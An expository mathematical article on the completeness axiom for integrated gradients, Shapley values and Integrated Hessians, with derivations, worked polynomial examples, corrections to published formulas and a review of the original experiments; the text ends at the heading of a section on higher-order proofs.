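# Completeness Axioms for Higher-Order Integrated Gradients

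## Integrated gradients and the completeness axiom

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It compares the model's output at the input of interest with its output at a reference input, and divides the difference among the input features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries of a loan application. The shares add up exactly to the difference. This property, called completeness, gives the shares a unit and a scale, and it is also a natural requirement for methods that score pairs or larger groups of features.

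Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients (IG) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They start from a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers and returns one, such as a network's score for the label "dog". The attribution problem is to assign each feature of a given input $x$ a number that measures how much the feature contributed to $f(x)$.

To say that a feature contributed to an output, we have to compare that output with what it would have been without the feature. Most networks have no setting for "without this pixel", so the user picks a baseline $x'$, a second input that stands for the absence of the features. This is often an all-black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. The attributions then explain $f(x) - f(x')$, so they depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example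 with $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. From the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives each feature $1/2$. From the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives $(0,1)$, because only the second feature changed. Both answers are correct for their baselines. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes is a problem when the baseline is black and the photograph shows a blackbird.

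The obvious first attempt at an attribution is the derivative of $f$ at the input, multiplied by the change in the feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan show how it fails with one variable and one ReLU, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$ that many networks use. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output climbs from 0 to 1 by the time $x$ reaches 1 and stays flat afterwards, so the derivative at the input is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. IG averages the derivative over the whole journey from baseline to input:

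$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is $1/2$ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, as completeness requires.

### Why the shares add up

The proof of completeness turns a function of many variables into a function of one. Let $h(t) = f(x' + t(x-x'))$ be the model's output after a fraction $t$ of the straight line, so that $h(0) = f(x')$ and $h(1) = f(x)$. By the chain rule,

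$$h'(t) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr).$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The fundamental theorem of calculus turns the left side into $h(1) - h(0) = f(x) - f(x')$. On the right, each term of the sum integrates to $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The 2017 paper assumes that $f$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is slightly too weak to guarantee completeness. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point to Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Integrating that derivative gives 0, so completeness fails. Their corrected version assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz (its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved) and differentiable at almost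 every point of the path. The second condition does not follow from the first. For example, $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is Lipschitz but has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$, which IG follows from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the IG attributions do not exist there.

The same argument proves completeness for any smooth curve from $x'$ to $x$, not just the straight line. Integrating each partial derivative along such a curve is called a "path method". Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with $f = x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where the share of $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the share of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas fill the unit square for any curve, so the total is always 1, but the split depends on the path. A curve that stays near the bottom edge before rising gives $x_1$ a share close to 0.

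The 2017 paper argues that fixing the total of the attributions matters when somebody uses the model's score as a number, as when a model sets insurance premiums from credit data, rather than just reading off the top label. Whether completeness is worth insisting on elsewhere is more contested.

### Cost sharing and the axioms that single out IG

IG also satisfies three other axioms that recur throughout this literature. Linearity means that the attributions for $af + bg$ are $a$ times those for $f$ plus $b$ times those for $g$. The null feature axiom, which other authors call dummy or sensitivity(b), requires zero attribution for any feature the model does not depend on. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features if swapping them leaves $f$ unchanged and their values are equal in both the input and the baseline.

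Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory behind the integrated gradients (IG) formula in 1974, for games with a continuum of players. In 1978, Billera, Heath and Raanan used it to set telephone rates that would share the cost of the service among callers. Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal telephone bills, according to *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982). Suppose a firm produces quantities $a_1,\dots,a_m$ of several goods at a joint cost $F(a)$. The Aumann–Shapley price $P_i$ of good $i$ is its marginal cost, averaged as production scales up in fixed proportions from nothing to $a$. The price times the quantity, $a_i P_i$, is the IG attribution to good $i$ with a zero baseline. The requirement that revenue equal cost, $\sum_i a_i P_i = F(a)$, is the completeness axiom, which was earlier called cost sharing.

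Samet and Tauman's theorems also make plain how much work that requirement does. They begin with four other axioms:

- prices do not depend on the units of measurement;
- goods that enter the cost only through their combined quantity, such as red cars and blue cars, have the same price;
- prices add when costs add;
- no price is negative if cost never falls as output grows.

The price rules that satisfy these four axioms are exactly the weighted averages of marginal cost along the ray from 0 to $a$, with any nonnegative weighting. Putting all the weight on the endpoint gives ordinary marginal-cost pricing, whose counterpart in machine learning is the gradient times the input. Only the uniform weighting also satisfies cost sharing. This follows from the case of a single good, where marginal cost can be any continuous function of the quantity and only the uniform weighting recovers the correct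 total cost for every such function. For example, if the cost is $F = x^2$, marginal-cost pricing at $x = 1$ collects 2, while the cost is 1.

The 2017 paper used a theorem from the cost-sharing literature to claim that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, the null feature axiom and implementation invariance (equal attributions for networks that compute the same function). Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in applying this theorem to neural networks. The theorem covers only cost functions that never decrease and cost shares that are never negative, but a network's output can rise or fall, so its attributions must be allowed to take either sign. The paper's path methods use monotone paths, on which no feature ever doubles back. Once negative attributions are allowed, methods with paths that double back satisfy the axioms too. For example, take $f = x_1x_2$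 with a zero baseline and the input $(1/2, 1)$, and follow the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, up to $(1,1)$, and back to $(1/2,1)$. The shares are $-1/2$ for $x_1$ and $1$ for $x_2$. They sum to $f = 1/2$, but $x_1$ gets a negative share even though $f$ never falls when $x_1$ rises. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if $f$ never decreases on the way from baseline to input, no share is negative. For analytic functions (those equal to their Taylor series near every point), the only methods that satisfy all the axioms are then averages of monotone path methods.

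A second claim from 2017, that IG is the only path method that satisfies the symmetry axiom, fails for a different reason. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in that case and bends in all others. This disproves the theorem as worded, although they call the counterexample artificial and see no reason to use it in practice.

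What replaced these claims is a set of results by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Each of the following leaves IG as the only candidate:

1. Among monotone path methods, which are complete already: symmetry together with affine scale invariance, meaning that a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius changes no attribution.
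2. Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. By proportionality, if $f$ depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the feature values.
3. Completeness, linearity, the null feature axiom and symmetric monotonicity. The last is a comparison of rates: if $f$ never rises faster in feature $i$ than $g$ does in feature $j$, then $i$'s share under $f$, per unit of change in the feature, is no larger than $j$'s under $g$. For ReLU networks the authors restate the condition with small finite steps in place of derivatives.
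4. For analytic functions: a fixed rule for dividing up monomials, plus the requirement that the attributions of the Taylor polynomials of $f$ around the baseline converge to the attributions of $f$. Completeness is not an assumption here. It follows from the rule.

Completeness thus helps determine IG uniquely, but only together with other axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose, and they treat the less common axioms, such as proportionality, as descriptions of the situations in which IG is the right choice.

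### The Shapley value and the division of a monomial

IG's main rival comes from the same tradition. The Shapley value divides the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ have their input values and all the others have their baseline values. Feature $i$ then gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

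where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The weights have a simple origin. Put the features in a random order, switch them one at a time from baseline to input, and credit each with the change in output at its own switch. The Shapley value is the average credit over all $n!$ orders. Within any one order the changes telescope to $f(x) - f(x')$, and so the averages sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ as well. Game theorists call this property efficiency. It is completeness again.

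Shapley proved in 1953 that, for games in which each player is either in or out, the Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the null feature axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that for continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy the same four axioms, including IG. They also explain how IG is related to the Shapley value. In a box with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner, the Shapley value averages over paths along the edges, while IG follows the diagonal. If one divides every feature into many small steps and treats each step as a separate player, the random paths concentrate around the diagonal, and for smooth $f$ the Shapley value of the steps approaches IG.

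Monomials bring out the difference most clearly. Let $f = x_1^{m_1}\cdots x_n^{m_n}$, written $x^m$ for short, with a zero baseline and total degree $|m| = m_1 + \dots + m_n$. At the point $tx$, the product of $x_i$ and the $i$-th partial derivative is $m_i\,t^{|m|-1}x^m$. Integrating over $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \frac{m_i}{|m|}\,x^m.$$

Integrated gradients gives each feature in a monomial a share equal to its exponent divided by the total degree. The Shapley value gives every feature in the monomial the same share, whatever its exponent. The monomial stays at zero until the last of its features is switched on, so that feature receives all the credit, and in a random order each feature is equally likely to be last.

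Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the example $f = x_1^{100}x_2$ at the input $(2,2)$, where $f = 2^{101}$. IG gives $100/101$ of this to $x_1$, and the Shapley value gives each feature half. They consider the equal split naive, given the structure of the function, but it has some justification, since neither feature produces anything without the other. The originators of IG discussed a similar case, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, where IG gives the whole value to $x_1$ and the Shapley value splits it evenly. They called the preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Their stronger objections to the Shapley value were practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to enumerate, whereas IG needs between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. The Shapley value also requires evaluating the model on inputs that take some features from the original input and the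 rest from the baseline, and these may resemble nothing in the training data.

With linearity, the monomial rule is enough to attribute any polynomial by hand. Sundararajan and Najmi report that for $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, IG gives $(180, 36)$ and the Shapley value gives $(170, 46)$. The cube expands into the terms $x_1^3$, $3x_1^2x_2$, $3x_1x_2^2$ and $x_2^3$, which equal 125, 75, 15 and 1 at this point. IG gives $x_1$ all of the first term, two thirds of the second and one third of the third, for a total of $125 + 50 + 5 = 180$. The Shapley value splits the two mixed terms equally, so $x_1$ gets $125 + 37.5 + 7.5 = 170$. Both pairs sum to 216, but only IG attributes the same amount, 36, to each unit of each feature, as proportionality requires.

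### Two small functions, and a reason to score pairs

Two polynomials are enough to carry most of the comparisons between higher-order methods. Both have two features, a zero baseline and the input $(1,1)$.

The first is $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, for which $f(1,1) = 2$. The term $x_1$ depends only on the first feature. The term $x_1x_2^2$ has degree three, so IG gives a third of it to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. The attributions are $(4/3, 2/3)$, compared with $(3/2, 1/2)$ for the Shapley value. Both pairs sum to 2. However, $4/3$ combines the effect of $x_1$ alone with part of its interaction with $x_2$, and the attributions alone are not enough to separate the two. The function $\tfrac43x_1 + \tfrac23x_2$, which has no interaction, has the same IG attributions at this input.

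The second example is a smooth version of XOR ("one or the other, but not both"): $f = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. It equals 1 at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and 0 at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Along the diagonal, both partial derivatives are $1 - 2t$, which is positive on the first half and negative on the second, so each integrates to zero. IG therefore gives both inputs zero attribution at $(1,1)$, just as it does at the baseline $(0,0)$. Completeness holds at both points because the output is 0 at both. The Shapley value also gives both inputs zero attribution at $(1,1)$.

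Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use a neural network that computes XOR to argue for scores on pairs of features. IG gave the same attributions when both features were off as when both were on. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies IG to the IG attributions, and it distinguished the two cases by giving the pair a negative score when both features were on. Such a score can capture the cancellation in the polynomial. At $(1,1)$ its three terms are $1$, $1$ and $-2$, so each feature alone raises the output, but together they cancel the gain. At the baseline all three terms are zero.

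Interactions also occur in ordinary language. Janizek and colleagues examined a transformer that classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence. The interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive, though "bad" by itself was negative. A convolutional network that misclassified the sentence had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". A list with one number per word cannot represent these interactions. A method that adds numbers for them must specify what all the numbers should sum to, and whether the $-2$ in the XOR example also counts toward the totals of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

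## Second-order completeness: Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians (IH), the method of Janizek and colleagues, can apply IG to the IG attributions because each attribution is itself a function of the input. The score for a pair of features is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \mathrm{IG}_j(\mathrm{IG}_i)(x),$$

the contribution of feature $j$ to the attribution of feature $i$. With $n$ features the scores form an $n \times n$ matrix. The entries off the diagonal are interactions, and Janizek and colleagues read the diagonal entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the main effect of feature $i$. The name comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives of a function.

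The XOR example left open whether the interaction term counts toward the totals of both features. In Integrated Hessians it does, because each row of the matrix sums to the IG attribution of its feature.

### Deriving the formulas

Write $\Delta = x - x'$ for the change from baseline to input, and $f_i$ and $f_{ij}$ for the first and second partial derivatives of $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 f_i(x' + s\Delta)\,ds.$$

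Applying IG to this function requires its derivative with respect to $x_j$. Suppose first that $j \neq i$. Then $x_j$ enters only through the point $x' + s\Delta$. A small change in $x_j$ moves that point by $s$ times as much, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_j}(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 s\, f_{ij}(x' + s\Delta)\,ds.$$

IG averages this derivative over the points $x' + t\Delta$ and multiplies the result by $\Delta_j$. At such a point, feature $i$ has moved only $t\Delta_i$ from its baseline value, and the inner path runs only as far as $x' + t\Delta$. So $t\Delta$ replaces $\Delta$ throughout the last formula, and

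$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \Delta_i\Delta_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\, f_{ij}(x' + st\Delta)\,ds\,dt \qquad (i \neq j).$$

The diagonal is different because $x_i$ enters $\mathrm{IG}_i$ in two places, inside $f_i$ and in the factor $\Delta_i$ in front of the integral. The product rule then produces an additional term with a first derivative:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 f_i(x' + st\Delta)\,ds\,dt + \Delta_i^2 \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\, f_{ii}(x' + st\Delta)\,ds\,dt.$$

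For $f = x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline and the input $(1,1)$, the mixed derivative is 1, so each off-diagonal score is the integral of $st$ over the unit square, which is $1/4$. On the diagonal, $f_{11} = 0$, but the first-derivative term contributes $1/4$ because $f_1 = x_2$ equals $st$ at the point $(st, st)$. All four entries are $1/4$, and they sum to $f(1,1) = 1$.

The derivation moves a derivative inside an integral, which is valid if the first and second partial derivatives of $f$ are continuous. Networks with sigmoid, SoftPlus or GELU activations meet this condition. Because ReLU networks do not, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, before computing scores.

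Anyone implementing Integrated Hessians from the paper needs to correct the diagonal formula, which has the mixed derivative $f_{ij}$ where $f_{ii}$ belongs. The misprint is in both the June 2020 preprint, where Janizek and colleagues put the formula in an appendix, and the final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (2021), where they moved it into the main text. Both versions also have a minus sign in the derivation that should be a plus, but the final off-diagonal formula is correct. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the correct diagonal formula in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023). They score each unordered pair once, so their value for the pair $\{i,j\}$ is $2\Gamma_{ij}$, and comparisons between the papers must allow for this factor of two.

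### Why the rows and the whole matrix add up

Row completeness follows from the completeness of IG in two lines. For any sufficiently smooth function $g$, the IG attributions of $g$ sum to $g(x) - g(x')$. Take $g = \mathrm{IG}_i$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^n \Gamma_{ij}(x) = \mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x') = \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

The term $\mathrm{IG}_i(x')$ vanishes because every IG attribution is zero at the baseline, where the factor in front of its integral is $x'_i - x'_i$. Adding up the rows and using completeness of IG once more gives total completeness:

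$$\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n \Gamma_{ij}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Janizek and colleagues argue that without total completeness, nobody would know how to interpret the scale of the interactions. Row completeness is the stronger requirement, given that IG is complete. If we add 1 to $\Gamma_{11}$ and subtract 1 from $\Gamma_{22}$, the total stays correct, but the first two rows no longer sum to the IG attributions of their features.

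The proof also depends on using the same baseline for both applications of IG. If the second application started from another point $z$, row $i$ would sum to $\mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(z)$, and the second term is generally not zero. For problems without one natural baseline, Janizek and colleagues propose Expected Hessians, which draw many baselines from the training data. Their formula uses each drawn baseline for both integrals, so the result is an average of IH matrices. Its rows sum to the averaged IG attributions, and all its entries sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output at the baselines.

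Like IG, any attribution method that is complete and gives zero at the baseline inherits row completeness when applied to itself. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove this in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* and call the property hierarchical efficiency. They also point out a precedent in game theory from 2001, when Kjell Hausken and Matthias Mohr split each player's Shapley value into contributions from all the players, in a matrix whose rows sum to the Shapley values. Baniecki and colleagues show that this matrix results from applying the Shapley value to itself. Integrated Hessians likewise applies IG to itself.

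### Why the first-order term is indispensable

Despite its name, Integrated Hessians also needs a first-derivative term to satisfy completeness, as a linear model shows. Let $f = 3x_1 + 5x_2$, with a zero baseline and the input $(1,1)$. All second derivatives are zero, so averaging the Hessian alone along the path gives a matrix of zeros, although the output rises by 8. The full diagonal formula gives $\Gamma_{11} = 3$ and $\Gamma_{22} = 5$, because the double integral of a constant is that constant. The matrix sums to 8, and each diagonal entry equals the IG attribution of its feature.

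The term appears only on the diagonal, so dropping it does not change the interactions. Someone who only wants to know which pairs interact most strongly can ignore the whole diagonal. But without the term, the scores lose their connection to the model's output.

### One integral instead of two

Both formulas evaluate the derivatives of $f$ only at points $x' + st\Delta$, which lie on the same straight line that IG uses. The two variables $s$ and $t$ matter only through their product, so a single integral is enough. Substitute $u = st$. For fixed $t$, $u$ runs from 0 to $t$ and $ds = du/t$, so for any integrable function $q$

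$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 q(st)\,ds\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac1t\int_0^t q(u)\,du\,dt = \int_0^1 q(u)\left(\int_u^1 \frac{dt}{t}\right)du = \int_0^1 (-\ln u)\,q(u)\,du.$$

The middle step swaps the order of integration. A given $u$ contributes for every $t$ between $u$ and 1. The weight $-\ln u$ is also the probability density of the product of two independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The IH formulas become

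$$\Gamma_{ij} = \Delta_i\Delta_j\int_0^1 (-u\ln u)\,f_{ij}(x'+u\Delta)\,du \qquad (i \neq j),$$

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \Delta_i\int_0^1(-\ln u)\,f_i(x'+u\Delta)\,du + \Delta_i^2\int_0^1(-u\ln u)\,f_{ii}(x'+u\Delta)\,du.$$

IG weights every point on the path equally, but IH does not. The weight on first derivatives, $-\ln u$, is infinite at the baseline and falls to zero at the input. It integrates to 1, with half of that in the first 19% of the path. The weight on second derivatives, $-u\ln u$, is zero at both ends and peaks at $u = 1/e$, about 37% of the way along the path. It integrates to $1/4$. The off-diagonal terms therefore give little weight to an interaction that appears only near the input.

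It may seem surprising that such uneven weights should add up to exactly the right total. Integration by parts confirms that they do. As in the proof for IG, let $h(u) = f(x' + u\Delta)$. By the chain rule, $h' = \sum_i \Delta_i f_i$ and $h'' = \sum_{i,j}\Delta_i\Delta_j f_{ij}$, so the sum of all the scores is

$$\int_0^1(-\ln u)\,h'(u)\,du + \int_0^1(-u\ln u)\,h''(u)\,du.$$

Integrate the second term by parts. The boundary terms vanish because $u\ln u$ is zero at $u = 1$ and tends to zero as $u$ does. The derivative of $-u\ln u$ is $-\ln u - 1$, which leaves

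$$\int_0^1(-u\ln u)\,h''(u)\,du = \int_0^1 (\ln u + 1)\,h'(u)\,du.$$

The logarithms cancel, leaving $\int_0^1 h'(u)\,du = f(x) - f(x')$. The same calculation with $f_i$ in place of $h'$ gives a second proof of row completeness, since $\sum_j \Delta_j f_{ij}$ is the derivative of $f_i$ along the path. The original calculation also shows that the recipe without first derivatives falls short by exactly $\int_0^1(-\ln u)\,h'(u)\,du$. In the linear example, the shortfall is the entire output of 8 units.

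### The two polynomials worked out

For polynomials one standard integral does all the work:

$$\int_0^1 (-u^k\ln u)\,du = \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}.$$

Take $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. At the point $(u,u)$ on the path, $f_1 = 1 + u^2$, $f_2 = 2u^2$, $f_{11} = 0$, and both $f_{12}$ and $f_{22}$ equal $2u$. Hence

$$\Gamma_{11} = 1 + \tfrac19 = \tfrac{10}{9}, \qquad \Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = 2\cdot\tfrac19 = \tfrac29, \qquad \Gamma_{22} = \tfrac29 + \tfrac29 = \tfrac49.$$

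In $\Gamma_{22}$, half of the score comes from the first derivative and half from the second. As a matrix,

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 10/9 & 2/9 \\ 2/9 & 4/9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows sum to $4/3$ and $2/3$, which are the IG attributions, and the whole matrix sums to 2, the change in output. Without the first-derivative terms, the matrix would sum to $2/3$. Baniecki and colleagues work through the same function and get the same scores.

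There is a quicker route through the monomial rule for IG. Feature $i$'s share of a monomial $x^m$ is $m_i/|m|$ times the same monomial, so a second application gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \frac{m_i m_j}{|m|^2}\,x^m,$$

on the diagonal as well as off it. This is the rule that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive, apart from their factor of two for unordered pairs. For $x_1x_2^2$ the exponents are 1 and 2 and the degree is 3, so IH divides the term into shares of $1/9$, $2/9$, $2/9$ and $4/9$. The separate term $x_1$ adds 1 to the top left corner.

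The matrix only partly separates main effects from interactions. The feature $x_2$ has no effect while $x_1$ is at its baseline, yet the matrix assigns it a "main effect" of $4/9$, which comes from the interaction. Only $4/9$ of the interaction term appears off the diagonal.

For the XOR polynomial $f = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each linear term adds 1 to its own diagonal entry. The product has degree two, with both exponents equal to 1, so a quarter of $-2$ goes to each of the four entries:

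$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/2 \\ -1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row sums to zero, in agreement with IG, so the whole matrix does too. Only half of the $-2$ appears as an interaction. The other half reduces the two main effects from 1 to $1/2$ each.

### Self completeness, sensitivity and symmetry

Janizek and colleagues list several more axioms, most of which carry over from IG. Linearity holds because IH is a composition of linear operations. Implementation invariance holds because the formulas depend only on the function a network computes. Three axioms specifically concern interactions.

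Self completeness means that if a feature's interaction scores are all zero, its main effect equals its IG attribution. This follows from row completeness, because the main effect is then the only nonzero entry that can remain in the feature's row. In an additive model, which is a sum of functions of single features, every interaction score is zero, so the main effects equal the IG attributions. However, a zero score does not prove that features act independently. For example, the two terms of $f = x_1x_2 - x_1^2x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ contribute $1/4$ and $-1/4$ to every entry by the monomial rule, so the whole matrix is zero. Yet $f$ equals $1/4$ at $(1, 1/2)$, and neither feature could produce that value alone because $f$ is zero whenever either feature is zero.

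Interaction sensitivity covers the case in which the input differs from the baseline in only two features, $i$ and $j$, and the output differs as well. Then

$$\Gamma_{ii} + \Gamma_{jj} + 2\Gamma_{ij} = f(x) - f(x'),$$

and all scores that involve other features are zero. The zeros follow from the factors $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ in the formulas, and total completeness supplies the equation. The axiom does not fix how the three terms share the difference.

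Interaction symmetry means that $\Gamma_{ij} = \Gamma_{ji}$, which the sum above already uses. It holds because the order of differentiation does not matter when the second derivatives are continuous (Schwarz's theorem). The columns of the matrix therefore also sum to the IG attributions. Because of symmetry, the scores cannot distinguish the influence of $j$ on the attribution of $i$ from the influence of $i$ on the attribution of $j$.

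A further axiom, symmetry preservation, needs a restriction that neither version of the paper states. Suppose that swapping features $i$ and $j$ leaves $f$ unchanged, and that the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Janizek and colleagues conclude that $\Gamma_{ki} = \Gamma_{kj}$ for any feature $k$. They apply the symmetry of IG to the function $\mathrm{IG}_k$, which requires the swap to leave $\mathrm{IG}_k$ unchanged. This holds when $k$ is a third feature, but not in general when $k$ is $i$ or $j$. For example, the XOR polynomial is symmetric in its two features, yet $\Gamma_{11} = 1/2$ and $\Gamma_{12} = -1/2$. Symmetry does guarantee that $\Gamma_{11} = \Gamma_{22}$ in this example.

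The missing restriction probably explains why the two versions contradict each other about the plain Hessian. Janizek and colleagues write in the preprint that second derivatives do not preserve symmetry, citing the product of two variables, but in the final version they write that second derivatives do preserve it, because of Schwarz's theorem. The product $x_1x_2$, for which $f_{11} = 0$ and $f_{12} = 1$, is a counterexample only if $k$ may be one of the two swapped features. IH also fails under that reading, for instance on $x_1 + x_2$. If $k$ has to be a third feature, both methods satisfy the axiom.

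### The original experiments

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians (IH) on running time, on simulated data with known interactions, and on a small XOR network. Their results support using IH, but none of the tests isolates the value of completeness.

**Running time.** *Explaining Explanations* timed each method as it scored all pairs of features for 1,000 samples. The models were five-layer networks with 128 units per layer, SoftPlus activations and 5, 50 or 500 input features. The slowest method was the Shapley Interaction Index, which averages the interaction of a pair over all subsets of the other features. Calculating it exactly takes exponentially many model evaluations in the number of features, so the paper estimated it from 200 random samples. Even this estimate did not finish with 500 features, where its projected running time was about 1,000 hours. IH needs a number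 of passes through the network that grows with the square of the number of features, and graphics processors can run much of that work in parallel. The preprint also noted that IH was slower than existing methods when there were few features, but the final version omits this. IH's speed advantage comes from gradients and parallel hardware, so an incomplete method built from the same derivatives, such as one without the first-order term, would be just as fast.

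**Remove and Retrain.** This benchmark originally tested attributions to single features. The tester deletes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model, and measures how quickly its performance declines. Interactions are harder to delete. In $x_1 + x_2 + 0.1x_3x_4$ the only interaction is between $x_3$ and $x_4$, but deleting $x_1$ and $x_2$ would do more damage because their main effects are larger. Janizek and colleagues therefore removed interactions from the labels of simulated data instead:

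1. They drew 10 features independently from a standard normal distribution and chose 20 of the 45 possible pairs.
2. Each label was a weighted sum of the same function $g$ applied to the 20 pairs, with random weights that summed to 1. The function was $\tanh(x_i + x_j)$, $\cos(x_i + x_j)$, the product, the maximum or the minimum.
3. They trained a three-layer network with 64 units per layer, which explained over 99% of the variance in the labels.
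4. Following each method's ranking, they multiplied the top interactions in the labels by random noise, retrained the network five times at each stage, and measured the error on held-out data.

The better the ranking, the faster the error should rise. For all five functions, the error rose faster with IH than with the heuristic methods, among them the Hessian at the input and ArchDetect, which compares the model's outputs with pairs of features switched on and off. The estimated Shapley Interaction Index did as well as IH. The preprint's main text says IH beat every existing method, but its appendix reports the tie. The final version states the tie in the main text. It also expands the comparison from four other methods to six, adding ArchDetect and the Shapley–Taylor index, another game-theoretic score, which also tied with IH.

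These ties are the most informative result about completeness. According to the paper's comparison of axioms, the Shapley–Taylor index is complete and the Shapley Interaction Index is not, yet both matched IH. The benchmark uses only the ranking of the pairs, so multiplying every IH score by ten would break completeness without changing the result. Janizek and colleagues say the choice between completeness and the recursive axioms of the Shapley Interaction Index, which define larger interactions from smaller ones, appears subjective.

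A second simulation, which appears only in the preprint, has the same limitation. Janizek and colleagues trained networks on five features and compared each method's ranking of the ten feature pairs with the true ranking, sample by sample. When the interactions were products, the rank correlation was 0.991 for IH, 0.992 for the Shapley Interaction Index and 0.008 for the Hessian. For maxima and minima, the correlations were 0.313, 0.271 and −0.086, respectively. With a zero baseline, IH puts half of each product off the diagonal and half into main effects. Because it splits every product the same way, comparing rankings cannot detect the split.

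The third test was the trained XOR network that motivated the method. When both features were on, both IG attributions were zero, but Janizek and colleagues report IH scores of 5.48 on the diagonal and −5.48 off the diagonal.

Much of this pattern follows from the axioms. If both IG attributions are zero, row completeness forces each interaction to be the negative of the main effect in its row, and interaction symmetry makes the two main effects equal, so only their shared value remains to be found. The experiment showed that it was 5.48, which makes the interaction negative, but completeness would have allowed any value, including zero. The Hessian at the input failed on this network because the output was flat around all the data points, so its second derivatives there were zero. That comparison supports integrating along a path, but it does not show that the scores need to add up to the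 change in output.

Janizek and colleagues come closest to using completeness in an example from language. Their sentiment model rated "a bad movie" negative with a confidence of 0.9981, and "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" negative with 0.9984. The adjectives' interactions with each other were positive. Their explanation is that more negative words have to share almost the same total negative credit, so each gets less than it would alone, and the positive interactions account for the reduction. Completeness alone does not require that division, because smaller main effects with no interaction between the adjectives could produce the same sum.

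## Completeness at third and higher orders

Integrated Hessians (IH) scores at most two features at a time, so it can fail to distinguish a three-way interaction from several two-way ones. Take these two functions, with a zero baseline and the input $(1,1,1)$:

$$f = 3x_1x_2x_3, \qquad g = \tfrac43(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) - \tfrac13(x_1+x_2+x_3).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ equal 3 at the input, and by the monomial rule they have the same IH matrix, with $1/3$ in each of its nine entries. But only $f$ contains a term that involves all three features. A third application of IG distinguishes the two functions by giving the triple a total score of $2/3$ under $f$ and zero under $g$.

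Integrated Gradients can be applied a fourth time, or $k$ times. The number of scores grows quickly with $k$, but their sum remains $f(x) - f(x')$. The two ways to prove this cover different classes of functions.

### The operator proof

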